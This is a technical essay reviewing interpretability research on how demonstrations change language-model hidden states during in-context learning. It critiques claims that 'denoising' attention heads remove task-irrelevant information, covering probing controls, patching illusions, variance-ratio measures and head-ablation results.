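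Shuffling is more useful when it targets a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that separate successful hidden states from failed ones. States from some positions in the text succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well using only a state's position. The control shuffled labels only among states from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still scored higher, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On SST-2, fragment length might be a similar shortcut, and shuffling labels among fragments of equal length would show how much of a probe's score it explains.

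*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task with random labels may be trivial and unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the language model's weights were random, so accuracy depends on the states as well. If individual words are easy to read from a state, any probe will therefore look less selective.

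Randomizing the model's weights would also provide a control. Even in an untrained transformer, attention mixes the words of a review into the last state, and a filter might pick out "wonderful" or "dull" from this mixture. The cleanest test of the filter would randomize only the layers below it, leaving the path to the answer words intact. If the filter still did well on new reviews, its accuracy would come mostly from the words and the labels. If accuracy fell to chance, the model's training must have made sentiment accessible in the state. Cho and colleagues do not report this control either.

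### Removing without rewriting

The trained decoder can also use information that the model's later layers ignore. In the imaginary cloud of names, the second coordinate separates men from women. Suppose the later layers ignore that coordinate and raise "Male" over "Female" in proportion to the first. The decoder could still learn to read the distinction from the second coordinate.

| Person | State | After projection | After encoder and trained decoder |
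|---|---|---|---|
| Man | (5, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Woman | (4, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Both methods keep only the value in the second coordinate. The projection leaves that value in the second coordinate, and the model still can't answer because the first coordinate is now zero for everyone. The trained decoder moves the value into the first coordinate, and the model answers correctly. The state contained each person's sex, but removing the original first coordinate would not have been enough for the model to answer.

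A stricter test would therefore use a pure projection, h ↦ hQQᵀ, where the columns of Q are r perpendicular unit vectors. A projection can remove parts of h but can't rotate or amplify what remains, so any improvement at that layer would have to come from removal. At rank 2, choosing the plane to keep takes 4,092 independent numbers, compared with 8,188 for the encoder and decoder. Four of their 8,192 weights are redundant because changes in one matrix can cancel changes in the other. Researchers would still need labels to choose the plane.

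The denoising step of Yang and colleagues comes close to this. If μ is the average state and the columns of V are the ten directions of greatest variance, it replaces each state with

$$\tilde h = \mu + (h-\mu)VV^\top$$

V is computed from the states alone, so training on labels can't explain the gain in accuracy. But Yang and colleagues applied the removal to few-shot states, which the demonstrations had already changed. They also added the average back, which preserves whatever the demonstrations add equally to every query. So the result doesn't show that the same removal would be enough to get accurate answers from a zero-shot state.

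Another check would keep the trained decoder but replace the encoder with random directions. If eight random directions did nearly as well as eight trained ones, what the encoder selects would hardly matter. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* includes controls with random directions and with random labels. It compares each result with the spread of its own control because the controls differed more in spread than in average, so a single random draw can be misleading.

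### Erasing a feature

Deleting a feature can show whether a model uses it. In amnesic probing, researchers remove from the hidden states whatever allows a linear probe to predict a property, then let the model continue and see whether its behaviour changes. LEACE makes the smallest change to the states that gives all classes the same average. A linear classifier trained in the usual way then does best by ignoring the state.

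For example, two men with states (5, 1) and (1, 1) have an average state of (3, 1), and two women with states (4, −1) and (2, −1) average (3, −1). Setting the second coordinate to zero makes both averages (3, 0) and leaves the first coordinate, fame, unchanged. If the model was using the second coordinate to choose between "Male" and "Female", its choices should get worse. Erasing a random direction with about the same variance should worsen them less.

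Erasing sentiment can't lower Llama 3.2-1B's open-ended accuracy on MR reviews, because the model gets none of them right without demonstrations. Researchers would have to measure the difference between the scores of "positive" and "negative", which can shrink even when another word scores highest, or choose a model that answers correctly without demonstrations. A null result would not be conclusive, because the model may also hold the information in a nonlinear form or recover it from earlier tokens in a later layer.

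### Directions that work although the model does not use them

Successful interventions can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies subspace patching, in which researchers run a model on one input but replace its state along a chosen direction with the value from another input. The output can change accordingly even if the model doesn't store the relevant information along that direction.

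Their smallest counterexample is a network that copies a number. It turns the input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then computes

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The signal travels through h₃. The value h₁ also contains x but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

The input 1 gives hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the input 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the second into the first along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the values to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5. The patch leaves h₃ unchanged and instead uses the difference in h₁ to activate h₂, a normally inactive pathway.

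They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence about Mary and John breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". They searched for directions that would make "John" the more likely continuation and measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's lead for "Mary" over "John". A reduction of more than 100% means that "John" takes the lead on average.

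| What they replaced | In a feed-forward block (%) | In the hidden state (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The entire activation | −8 | 123.6 |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect came from the disconnected part of the direction, which can't influence the block's output by itself. Replacing everything in the block slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary". A search even found a stronger direction after the block's weights were replaced with random numbers. In the hidden state, by contrast, the effect hardly depended on the disconnected part.

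The filter also acts on the hidden state of the last token, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely because every update at that position passes through this state. But a patch reads and writes along the same direction, while the filter can read along one direction and write along another. In the toy network, an encoder could read h₁ and a decoder could write half that value to h₂. The output would still be x, even with h₃ erased. In a language model, the filter could read a pattern that the later layers don't use and write it in a form that they do use.

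One way to check is to measure how much ordinary states vary along the directions the decoder writes. If they hardly vary there, the filter has probably opened a dormant path. Covariance flux doesn't measure this variation, because it depends on how the states vary along the directions the encoder reads.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such findings as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the test for the illusion would classify even the genuine pathway as an illusion. In the toy network, part of the direction of h₃ can't affect the output. When they patched only along the rest, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

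That number depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length one. Scaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to this length gives an output of 5, so the genuine pathway passes. The illusory direction also passes, because a network with a single output number has only one direction that matters. The toy network shows how a patch can open a dormant path, but it is too simple to settle the dispute about the test.

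Wu and colleagues also note that patching the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to a behavior, so one that shifts nearly half of the preference is significant. This disagreement matters little for the filter, which has a large effect on accuracy, but the model itself may not rely on the pattern that the filter uses.

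### What models do without a filter

Some evidence doesn't depend on a probe. If a model already labels reviews correctly without demonstrations, that ability can't be attributed to a filter. Llama 3.2-1B averages only 0.98% zero-shot accuracy over six datasets, but the other models that Cho and colleagues tested do considerably better. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent, with open-ended scoring.

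| Model | SST-2 | MR | FP | SST-5 | AG News | Subjective | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 4.49 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3-8B | 17.38 | 0.00 | 27.34 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 7.65 |
| Llama 3-13B Instruct | 63.48 | 11.13 | 70.70 | 4.30 | 13.67 | 0.00 | 27.21 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 43.55 | 28.13 | 8.40 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 13.44 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct | 56.05 | 74.21 | 13.48 | 0.39 | 1.37 | 0.00 | 24.25 |
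| Qwen 2.5-7B | 48.05 | 69.53 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 19.76 |

(The last two averages follow from the figures in their rows. Cho and colleagues print averages for these models that belong to other rows.)

An answer that scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary also scores higher than the other permitted labels, so restricted accuracy is at least as high as open-ended accuracy. Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct would therefore label at least 74.21% of the MR reviews correctly under restricted scoring. Since guessing gives 50%, its zero-shot run must contain information about sentiment that reaches the output without a filter. Low open-ended accuracy doesn't imply low restricted accuracy, however. Llama 3.2-1B has an open-ended accuracy of zero on MR, which is compatible with almost any restricted accuracy.

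The high figures also weaken the claim that a zero-shot state is non-selective. On MR, the zero-shot state of Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct usually leads to the intended kind of answer, and eight demonstrations raise accuracy only from 74.21% to 89.84%. On SST-5, where the reviews are similar but the answers are "poor", "bad", "neutral", "good" and "great", the same model's zero-shot accuracy is 0.39%. The model probably still represents the sentiment of a review but doesn't use those five words by default.

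Results with instructions, which contain no labelled examples, support this reading. For Qwen 2.5-3B, an instruction that named the task and the permitted answers raised accuracy from 28.13% to 84.38% on MR, from 8.40% to 72.85% on FP and from 0.59% to 67.19% on AG News. The model could evidently sort news by topic without any labelled articles in the prompt. This doesn't prove that the plain zero-shot state already contained the topic, because an instruction placed before the text can change how the model processes it.

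Instructions can also lower accuracy. Asking Qwen 2.5-7B to predict the sentiment reduced its accuracy on MR from 69.53% to 0.59%, and naming the two answers raised it only to 4.30%. With the answers named, the same model reached 84.77% on SST-2. The request is unlikely to have removed the model's ability to judge a review, so the model probably began its answer with a token other than the expected label. On Subjective, all six models scored 0.00% with or without instructions.

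Restricted scoring would remove most of this noise, but a model may also favour one label regardless of the input. To correct for this, researchers calibrate the model's probabilities. They give it an input without content, such as "N/A", record the probability of each label, and divide the probabilities for real inputs by these values. Suppose a model gives "positive" 0.06 and "negative" 0.03 after a bad review, but 0.08 and 0.02 after "N/A". Dividing gives 0.75 for "positive" and 1.5 for "negative", so the corrected answer is "negative", which is right. Calibration uses no labelled examples, so the model can't have learned from it to tell good reviews from bad. If calibrated accuracy is high, the model could already tell them apart, but its constant preference for one label hid this.

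TART, a method from 2023, separates the information in a model's representations from the model's use of it. A small second network learns to infer labels from examples by training on artificial classification problems, then does the same with a language model's representations of real texts. It still needs labelled examples of the real task, but they don't change its weights. If it did better than the language model with the same examples, the representations would contain more information about the task than the language model used.

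### Several questions about the same names

None of this shows that one state holds many tasks at once. Cho and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from a single query. They plot the scores the model gives to selected words after "Donald Trump, label:", where answers to different questions compete. They also trained one filter for each dataset, but no two filters were trained on different questions about the same inputs. SST-2 and MR even share the same question and differ only in their texts.

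A list of well-known people would be a good starting point, since a low-rank filter for their professions did better than the unfiltered model. Researchers could train further filters for sex and nationality on the same names and at the same layer, then test them all on new names. However, a filter for sex could rely on first names such as Marie, or on profession if most politicians on the list were men. Using only surnames and balancing the sexes within each profession would avoid both problems.

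If every filter worked, we could then ask whether the tasks occupy different directions. Two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 2,048-dimensional space are almost at right angles, with an average squared cosine of 8/2,048, or about 0.004, between a direction in one and its projection onto the other. Filters for sex and profession could therefore look separate by chance. The comparison should include two filters trained for the same task from different random starting weights. If those were just as far apart, the angle between filters would mostly reflect how they were trained. A better test would check whether each filter keeps the answer to its own question and loses the answers to the others.

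## Is information removed, or is the task signal made larger?

If the zero-shot state does hold the answer, mixed with a lot of other information, demonstrations could help by shrinking the other information or by enlarging the part of the state that carries the answer. Eccentricity and covariance flux both rise with enough demonstrations, and Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the other information shrinks. They describe a state with high eccentricity as "a purer representation with less extraneous information". But purity is a proportion, so a state can also become purer when the answer's part grows and the amount of extraneous information stays the same.

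### Two routes to the same numbers

Suppose hidden states vary along four directions, with variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and only the third direction separates the labels. The total variance is 10, so eccentricity is 4/10 = 0.40. An ideal filter would pass the task direction unchanged and block the other three, which gives a flux of 2/10 = 0.20. The table compares what happens when the variance in the other directions shrinks and when the variance in the task direction grows. The last column uses the entropy formula for a Gaussian distribution.

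| State | Task variance | Other variances | Eccentricity | Flux | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Others partly shrunk | 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.55 |
| Others shrunk further | 2 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −3.20 |
| Task partly enlarged | 4 | 4, 3, 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | +0.35 |
| Task enlarged further | 16 | 4, 3, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | +1.04 |

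Both routes end at two thirds on both measures, so we can't tell from the measures which route a model took, even if we use them together. Multiplying every variance by the same number leaves a ratio unchanged, so making everything else eight times smaller gives the same values on both measures as making the task signal eight times larger.

Either removing other information or enlarging the task signal could produce the dip in eccentricity on SST-2. Cho and colleagues attribute the dip to compression that starts with the largest direction, which is irrelevant to the task. In the table, eccentricity falls from 0.40 to 0.29 when the other directions shrink, but it also falls from 0.40 to 0.33 when the task direction grows. In both cases, it is low when the task direction has just become as large as the largest of the others. The plots in which sentiment moves from the third direction to the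 first are also compatible with both routes, because the directions are ranked by variance and a direction can rise in the ranking by growing.

The entropy column does separate the two cases, since shrinking the other directions lowers entropy by 3.20 nats, while enlarging the task direction raises it by 1.04. Cho and colleagues use the entropy formula to justify measuring information by variance, but entropy depends on the actual size of each variance, which their two measures divide out. Entropy can also fall when no information is lost. Halving every coordinate of every state lowers it, even though doubling them would recover the original states.

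### The trained filter has a scale of its own

The flux values in the table assume a filter that passes the task direction at its original size. Training doesn't enforce this. The filter is the product of two freely trained matrices, and Cho and colleagues report no step that normalizes it. If the filter multiplies everything it passes by c, the flux is multiplied by c². A filter that halves the task direction would give 0.05 before the change and 0.17 after it. One that doubles it would give 0.80 and 2.67, and 2.67 can't be a share because it is greater than 1.

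A measured flux of 0.40 therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the variance concerns the task. Fluxes for different numbers of demonstrations can still be compared by their ratio, as long as the layer and the filter stay the same, because c² cancels. In all three versions of the example, the flux grows by a factor of 3.3. Comparisons between layers or models involve different filters, so part of any difference may come from the filters' scales.

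The filter has up to eight directions and can amplify some more than others. Even within one layer, if variance moved from a weakly amplified direction to a strongly amplified one, the flux would rise without any change outside those directions.

### How a network that only adds can remove

Since attention heads can only add to the hidden state, they can remove something only by writing against it. Let h be the state's value along one direction, say profession, and a what a head adds along that direction. Across a set of queries,

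$$\operatorname{Var}(h+a) = \operatorname{Var}(h) + \operatorname{Var}(a) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(h,a)$$

When a head adds a to the state h, the variance falls only if the covariance of h and a is below −½Var(a). Suppose Var(h) is 4 and the head writes minus half of h. Then Var(a) is 1, the covariance is −2, and the new variance is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1. To reduce the variance this way, the head has to write different amounts for a president and a physicist, each opposite to what the state already contains.

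Amplifying the task signal can have a similar effect to removing other information, because layer normalization rescales the state. Suppose a state is (3, 1), where the first coordinate stands for profession and the second for sex. A head that adds (−2.5, 0) cancels most of the profession and gives (0.5, 1). If a different head adds (0, 5) to the original state instead, the profession is unchanged and the result is (3, 6). Scaled to length one, both results become (0.45, 0.89), so the next block receives the same input in both cases.

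The unscaled sums still differ, though, and later layers can overturn a small task signal left after a removal more easily than a large one. If a further block adds (1, 0), the first state becomes (1.5, 1), where profession leads again. The second becomes (4, 6), where sex still leads.

Cho and colleagues describe the work of a denoising head in terms closer to amplification than the name suggests. They examined head 15 in the ninth layer of Llama 3.2-1B on a few SST-2 prompts. From the last colon, it attends mainly to words in the query that carry sentiment. They write that such heads work by "amplifying task-related representations, so as to relatively reduce task-irrelevant information". Because the reduction is relative, the irrelevant part need not get any smaller on this description. The attention weights also show only where the head reads, not whether its output opposes something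 already in the state.

A few-shot state can also contain less irrelevant variance without any having been removed. Demonstrations draw attention away from the query, as the equation of Xiong and colleagues shows. If this scaled the query's contribution to a head's output by 0.3, and nothing else changed from query to query, the variance the head adds would fall to 0.3², or 9%, of its zero-shot value. The profession of the person in the query might then be represented more weakly than in a zero-shot run because less of that information arrived. Comparing the two runs at one layer would show a reduction, but calling it removal would be misleading.

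Yang (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, tracks task vectors through the layers after they are inserted and finds some evidence for amplification. The model mostly rotates vectors inserted early toward directions relevant to the task, which raises the scores of the relevant labels. It mainly changes the magnitude of vectors inserted late. These results cover only the inserted vector, so other directions in the hidden state might still shrink at the same time.

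### Heads that push against the right answer

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that, in three small Pythia models, some of the heads that respond to the demonstrations' labels write against an answer. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and a fifth pair for the model to label. For example, if the rule assigns A to sums above 7 and B to the rest, (3, 5) and (4, 5) are labelled A, and (1, 2) and (2, 3) are labelled B.

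To find out what each head contributes, Wang compared prompts that had the same query but followed different rules. Changing the rule changed the model's lead for the correct label, measured as the difference between the two labels' log probabilities. Wang then estimated how much of this change each head caused directly. A head is a writer if it contributed at least 5% of the change in the right direction, and a canceller if it contributed at least 5% in the wrong direction. Across six settings (three models, each tested on two families of rules), there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, where a head can count once in each family.

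The roles held on 500 new prompts per setting. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised the lead by 0.13 to 0.29 nats, while doing the same to the writers lowered it by 0.25 to 0.99. In one setting, the smallest model's lead fell by 0.25 without its writers and rose by 0.29 without its cancellers, but removing both groups left it almost unchanged, so a test of the whole population would have missed both effects.

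Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, from a starting point of between 54.6% and 60.8% on a task with two answers. The changes in the lead for the correct label are better evidence, because an intervention could raise accuracy just by pushing the model toward the more common label. In one of the rule families, the label depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. If the numbers are drawn at random, always answering "not divisible" would be right about 71% of the time. Replacing the *writers* with their average outputs also raised accuracy in this family, by 4.0 to 8.8 points, even though it reduced the lead for the correct label.

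Wang's results show that suppression happens and that it depends on what the prompt contains. For the strongest canceller in each setting, shuffling the content its attention weights were applied to removed 52% to 83% of its opposing contribution. This is consistent with the requirement that a cancelling head write something different for different prompts. Of the 27 cancellers, 23 had a writer in an earlier layer, so those 23 had something to oppose.

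But Wang's cancellers don't fit the removal view, which requires heads that suppress information about a person's profession and leave information about the person's sex intact. The cancellers act along the difference between the two permitted labels, which is the task direction, and they weaken the correct answer. Their effect also depends on the task. When the task was to name antonyms, one group of cancellers in Pythia-410M supported the right answer, and removing that group lowered the correct word's score by 1.56.

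### Interference that the examples bring in

Demonstrations can also add material that hurts a model's performance. Ali, Wolf and Titov (2026), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, used a task in which each word is followed by its number of vowels, such as "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →". The right answer is 3. A model that answers 2 or 5 has probably copied a label from the prompt, which they call a copying error.

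They used integrated gradients to look for neurons that make such errors more likely. This method raises each neuron's weights gradually from zero to their actual values and adds up the effect on the output. They scored neurons on 300 prompts, then used another 100 to choose one block of the network and what share of its neurons, between 1% and 10%, to prune by setting their weights to zero. The selection used only vowel counting, yet the pruned models usually improved on other tasks as well, such as putting verbs into the past tense or naming a country's capital, and losses were rare and small. The models ranged from GPT-2 to LLaMA and included Mamba, which is not a transformer.

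Ali and colleagues also report that pruned models had better task vectors, and they infer that the pruned neurons had interfered with recognizing the task. If so, a model's state still contains interference after the model has processed the demonstrations, and removing it helps. This resembles what removal is supposed to achieve, but the interference remained until the researchers pruned the model, and much of it seems to have come from the demonstrations. A better task vector also doesn't show whether pruning reduced the unwanted information or strengthened the task signal.

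Researchers use contradictory demonstrations to test how a model handles a rival task in the prompt. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, asked models to work out from examples which arithmetic operation to apply, and changed one example to follow a different operation. A second task taught invented words. Across both tasks, the single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, and accuracy fell even when seven of the eight examples were correct. When the wrong example turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, Qwen3-4B's new answer matched that example's operation 81% of the time.

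Linear probes detected both operations in the early and middle layers. To see when the model began to use them, Jiao and colleagues changed the prompts to ask for the operation itself and applied the logit lens. The probabilities of both operations were negligible until the late layers, where they rose together. In the last layer shown, the probabilities were 0.39 for the correct operation and 0.22 for the wrong one. Without the bad example, they were 0.53 and 0.00.

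The rival task evidently survived to the end of the network, and when it lost to the correct task, it lost because its signal was weaker. This is evidence that a model doesn't have to erase one task before it can answer with another. It doesn't rule out the removal view, since a model might still erase unused tasks when the examples are consistent. Here the wrong example was real evidence for the wrong operation, so a model that combines the evidence from its examples should keep that possibility open. The competing information also came from the demonstrations, while the view of Cho and colleagues concerns information that comes with the query.

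Jiao and colleagues also found opposing heads, mainly in late layers, whose support for the correct operation over the wrong one drops sharply when the bad example appears. Masking five of them improved Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by a relative 10.3%, which would raise 50% to about 55%. The same intervention never improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy by as much as 2%. These heads again seem to weaken the right answer more than they remove interference with it.

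### Compression across the layers

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, report a pattern that sounds much like removal. They gave models several related tasks, such as naming the next letter, naming the previous one or converting a letter to upper case, with 15 demonstrations per prompt. For each pair of tasks t and t′, they divided the variance of the states within the tasks by the squared distance between the tasks' average states:

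$$\frac{\operatorname{var}_t + \operatorname{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \bar h_t - \bar h_{t'}\rVert^2}$$

The sum of these values over all pairs fell through the early layers, reached its minimum near the layer where inserting the state as a task vector worked best, and then rose through the later layers. After that minimum, decoding the state directly into an answer became increasingly successful. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the early layers compress the demonstrations into a representation of the task and the later layers expand it to take in the query and produce the answer.

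The U-shaped curve appeared in several transformers and in Mamba. A 6.7-billion-parameter model did not show the curve with random weights but developed it during training, so stacking layers is not enough to produce it. Compression was stronger in larger models and with more demonstrations.

This measure is also a ratio. If two tasks each have a variance of 4 and their averages are a squared distance of 4 apart, the value is 1. It drops to 0.25 if both variances shrink to 1, or if the variances stay the same and the squared distance grows to 16. Some of the "compression" may therefore come from the tasks' averages moving apart, and some of the "expansion" from them moving closer together.

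The two teams also measure variance from different sources. In the letter tasks, Jiang and colleagues kept the query fixed and changed only the demonstrations, so a small variance within a task means that different demonstrations of the same rule lead to nearly the same state. Cho and colleagues measure how much states differ from query to query. A model could represent its demonstrations compactly and still keep every irrelevant detail about the person in the query. This difference also explains why both teams can be right when one finds expansion in later layers and the other finds concentration.

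### Measurements that would decide it

The simplest missing evidence is the size of the variance along directions the task does not need. Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions the trained encoder reads, and let Σₖ be the covariance of the raw states with k demonstrations. The two quantities to plot are

$$T_k = \operatorname{tr}(Q^\top \Sigma_k Q), \qquad N_k = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_k) - T_k$$

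T is the variance along the task directions, and N is the remaining variance. If demonstrations remove information, N should fall as k grows while T stays about the same or falls less. If they amplify the task signal, T should rise and N need not fall. Both could happen together, and the plot would then show how much each contributes. Using Q also removes the filter's arbitrary scale. The measurement requires no new training, since Cho and colleagues already had the filters and the few-shot states. It has to use states before normalization, because rescaling can make removal and amplification look identical.

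A fall in N would show that irrelevant variation became smaller, but not that the information was gone. In the worked example, shrinking a variance from 4 to 0.5 divides every deviation by about 2.8, and a probe can undo this with weights 2.8 times as large. The information is gone only if a probe can no longer recover the answer to another question.

A list of names with known sexes and professions would be enough to test whether demonstrations remove information. Researchers would put eight demonstrations about sex before each name, then train a new probe to predict the profession from the state at the last colon. The probe should be new because one trained on zero-shot states might fail even if the demonstrations had only moved the information to other directions. A second set of prompts, with eight demonstrations of an unrelated task, would control for the attention that any long prompt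 takes away from the query.

If the new probe predicted professions as well with demonstrations about sex as without them, the demonstrations would have changed which information the model uses and left the rest readable. If it did worse, comparing successive layers of the same run would show why. A profession that never becomes readable at the last colon was never carried there in that form, whereas one that is readable in layer 6 but not in layer 12 would be a clear case of removal.

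## Which attention heads do the work when the correct label is missing

Probing for lost professions would show whether information disappears, but not which part of the model removes it. Cho and colleagues looked for attention heads that seem to remove information, switched them off and measured accuracy. Their most striking results come from prompts that never include the correct label.

A prompt might contain eight enthusiastic film reviews, all labelled "positive", followed by the query "a tedious, charmless mess". The model can't copy the correct label, "negative", because it doesn't appear in the prompt, and copying will push the model toward "positive". To answer correctly, the model has to recognize that the labels express sentiment, judge the new review, produce the word "negative" and resist copying.

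The missing label is easy to produce in this case because "negative" is the obvious opposite of "positive". It is harder on SST-5, where Llama 3.2-1B produced the missing label only 2.93% of the time, and on Subjective, where five of the six models never produced it. Averaged over the six datasets, every model still did better with demonstrations that lacked the correct label than with no demonstrations. There were exceptions on individual datasets, such as SST-2, where the accuracy of Llama 3-13B Instruct fell from 63.48% without demonstrations to 29.59% with eight that lacked the correct label.

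### What copying explains

*Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same group, describes copying in three steps. First, the model forms a summary of each review at the colon before its label. Attention heads then carry this summary to the label itself, so the hidden state at the word "positive" contains both the label and a summary of its review. Finally, induction heads at the last colon compare the query's summary with those stored at the labels and copy the labels whose reviews are most similar to the query.

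They tested these steps in Llama 3 8B by blocking attention between particular positions in every layer. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen connections. With four demonstrations and nothing blocked, the model's accuracy under restricted scoring averaged 68.55% across six classification datasets.

| Blocked connection | Change in accuracy (points) | Control |
|---|---|---|
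| From each demonstration's text to its colon | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| From the query's text to the last colon | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| From each demonstration's colon to its label | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| From the labels to the last colon | −10.22 | −0.06 |

Blocking the last connection stops the copying, but accuracy is still 58.33%, compared with 50.65% without demonstrations. The demonstrations must therefore also help in some other way, even when the prompt contains the right label. Information could pass to the last colon from the earlier colons, where the model has already processed the earlier reviews. However, blocking all attention between colons lowered accuracy by only 1.56 points.

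In Llama 3 70B, more than half of the induction heads did not favour the correct labels. Such heads copy whatever the prompt contains, so they all favour "positive" when the prompt has only positive examples. Cho, Kato and colleagues illustrate the gap in their account with a conference poster that lists Taylor Swift as a singer, Donald Trump as a politician and Ian Goodfellow as a researcher. The model can label Geoffrey Hinton by copying "Researcher" from Goodfellow's line, but without that line it has no suitable label to copy.

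Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a similar mechanism in three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They also wrote down how much attention a copying head should give to the labels whose examples match the query. If n of N labels match, the share is

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + S}$$

where L is the head's preference for a matching label over a non-matching one. S stands for the rest of the prompt, mainly the first token, where these heads put attention they have no other use for. The non-matching labels get (N − n) divided by the same denominator.

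In a hypothetical case with N = 8, L = 2 and S = 20, the head gives four matching labels 55% of its attention and the four others 7%. If no label matches, all eight are wrong and together receive 8/28, or 29%, so the head copies wrong labels more strongly when the correct one is missing. Gao and Gao fitted the formula to prompts with at least one match, and it failed on longer prompts, so these figures show only the likely direction of the effect.

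Most of the experiments used invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". When the labels were ordinary words for the two classes, the copying heads still accounted for the part of the answer that followed the demonstrations, but the part that followed the words' meaning came from outside the traced mechanism. Predicting a missing label such as "negative" depends on that second part, because no demonstration links a bad review to the label.

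### How to find a denoising head

Cho and colleagues propose that another group of heads compensates where copying fails. To find these heads, they run prompts with eight demonstrations and measure the covariance flux of the last-token states after a given layer. They then set the output of each head in that layer to zero, one at a time, and remeasure the flux on the same prompts. A head counts as a denoising head if zeroing it lowers the flux by more than 5% of its original value, for example from 0.40 to 0.37.

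The method selects heads by flux rather than eccentricity because eccentricity can rise or fall when a head does something useful. The exact cut-off doesn't seem to matter much. For Llama 3.2-1B on SST-2 with the label unseen, any cut-off from just above 0% to 20% picked out heads whose removal did more damage than removing random heads. But the method measures flux only in the head's own layer, so it can miss a head that affects flux only in later layers.

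With a cut-off of 3.5%, Llama 3.2-1B has denoising heads in almost every layer. It also has heads with the opposite effect, whose removal raises the flux. Denoising heads outnumber these only in the middle and later layers, where the demonstrations change the two compression measures most.

Few of the denoising heads are induction heads, even though both kinds occur in similar layers. Cho and colleagues score induction by how strongly a head attends from the last token to the demonstration labels. By this measure, denoising heads are mostly not copying labels. They may still depend on heads that do, because a head's input includes the output of earlier layers.

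To see whether different tasks share these heads, the team compared the 1% of heads with the largest drop in flux on each dataset, about five of the model's 512. A few heads appeared for several datasets, but most were specific to one. Head 15 in layer 9, which attends to sentiment words in the query, is one of the shared heads. Excluding attention to the first token of the prompt, its attention from the last colon falls almost entirely on the query.

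A head that attends only to the query still needs a signal for which of the query's words matter. Where a head attends depends on the state at the position it works from, and Cho and colleagues suggest that part of the last colon's state specifies what the head attends to. The demonstrations must have either added that information to the colon's state earlier or changed the states of the query's words, which can also attend to the demonstrations.

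One candidate for the first route is head 11 in layer 6. It attends from the last colon to the earlier colons, and accuracy drops sharply without it. Cho and colleagues compare its effect to adding a task vector. If they are right, the demonstrations first add a signal about the task, and the denoising heads act on it three layers later. Some of what looks like removal would then depend on that added signal.

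### What happens without these heads

In the main experiment, the researchers set the outputs of all the denoising heads they found to zero at once. As a control, they remove the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table shows open-ended accuracy in percent, averaged over six datasets. In the ordinary setting, the demonstrations are a random sample, so they usually include the right label.

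| Model | Setting | All heads | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | Ordinary | 71.02 | 55.04 | 67.29 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Unseen label | 14.54 | 1.06 | 10.65 |
| Llama 3-8B | Ordinary | 77.63 | 72.05 | 76.38 |
| Llama 3-8B | Unseen label | 21.66 | 7.52 | 18.94 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Ordinary | 73.97 | 68.41 | 74.31 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Unseen label | 23.49 | 11.59 | 26.82 |
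| Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct | Ordinary | 77.24 | 75.57 | 77.28 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct | Unseen label | 48.70 | 37.51 | 46.32 |

To save compute, the team searched only 7 of the 32 layers in Llama 3-8B and half of the 36 layers in each Qwen model. Removing all denoising heads in these models could therefore have a larger effect than the team measured.

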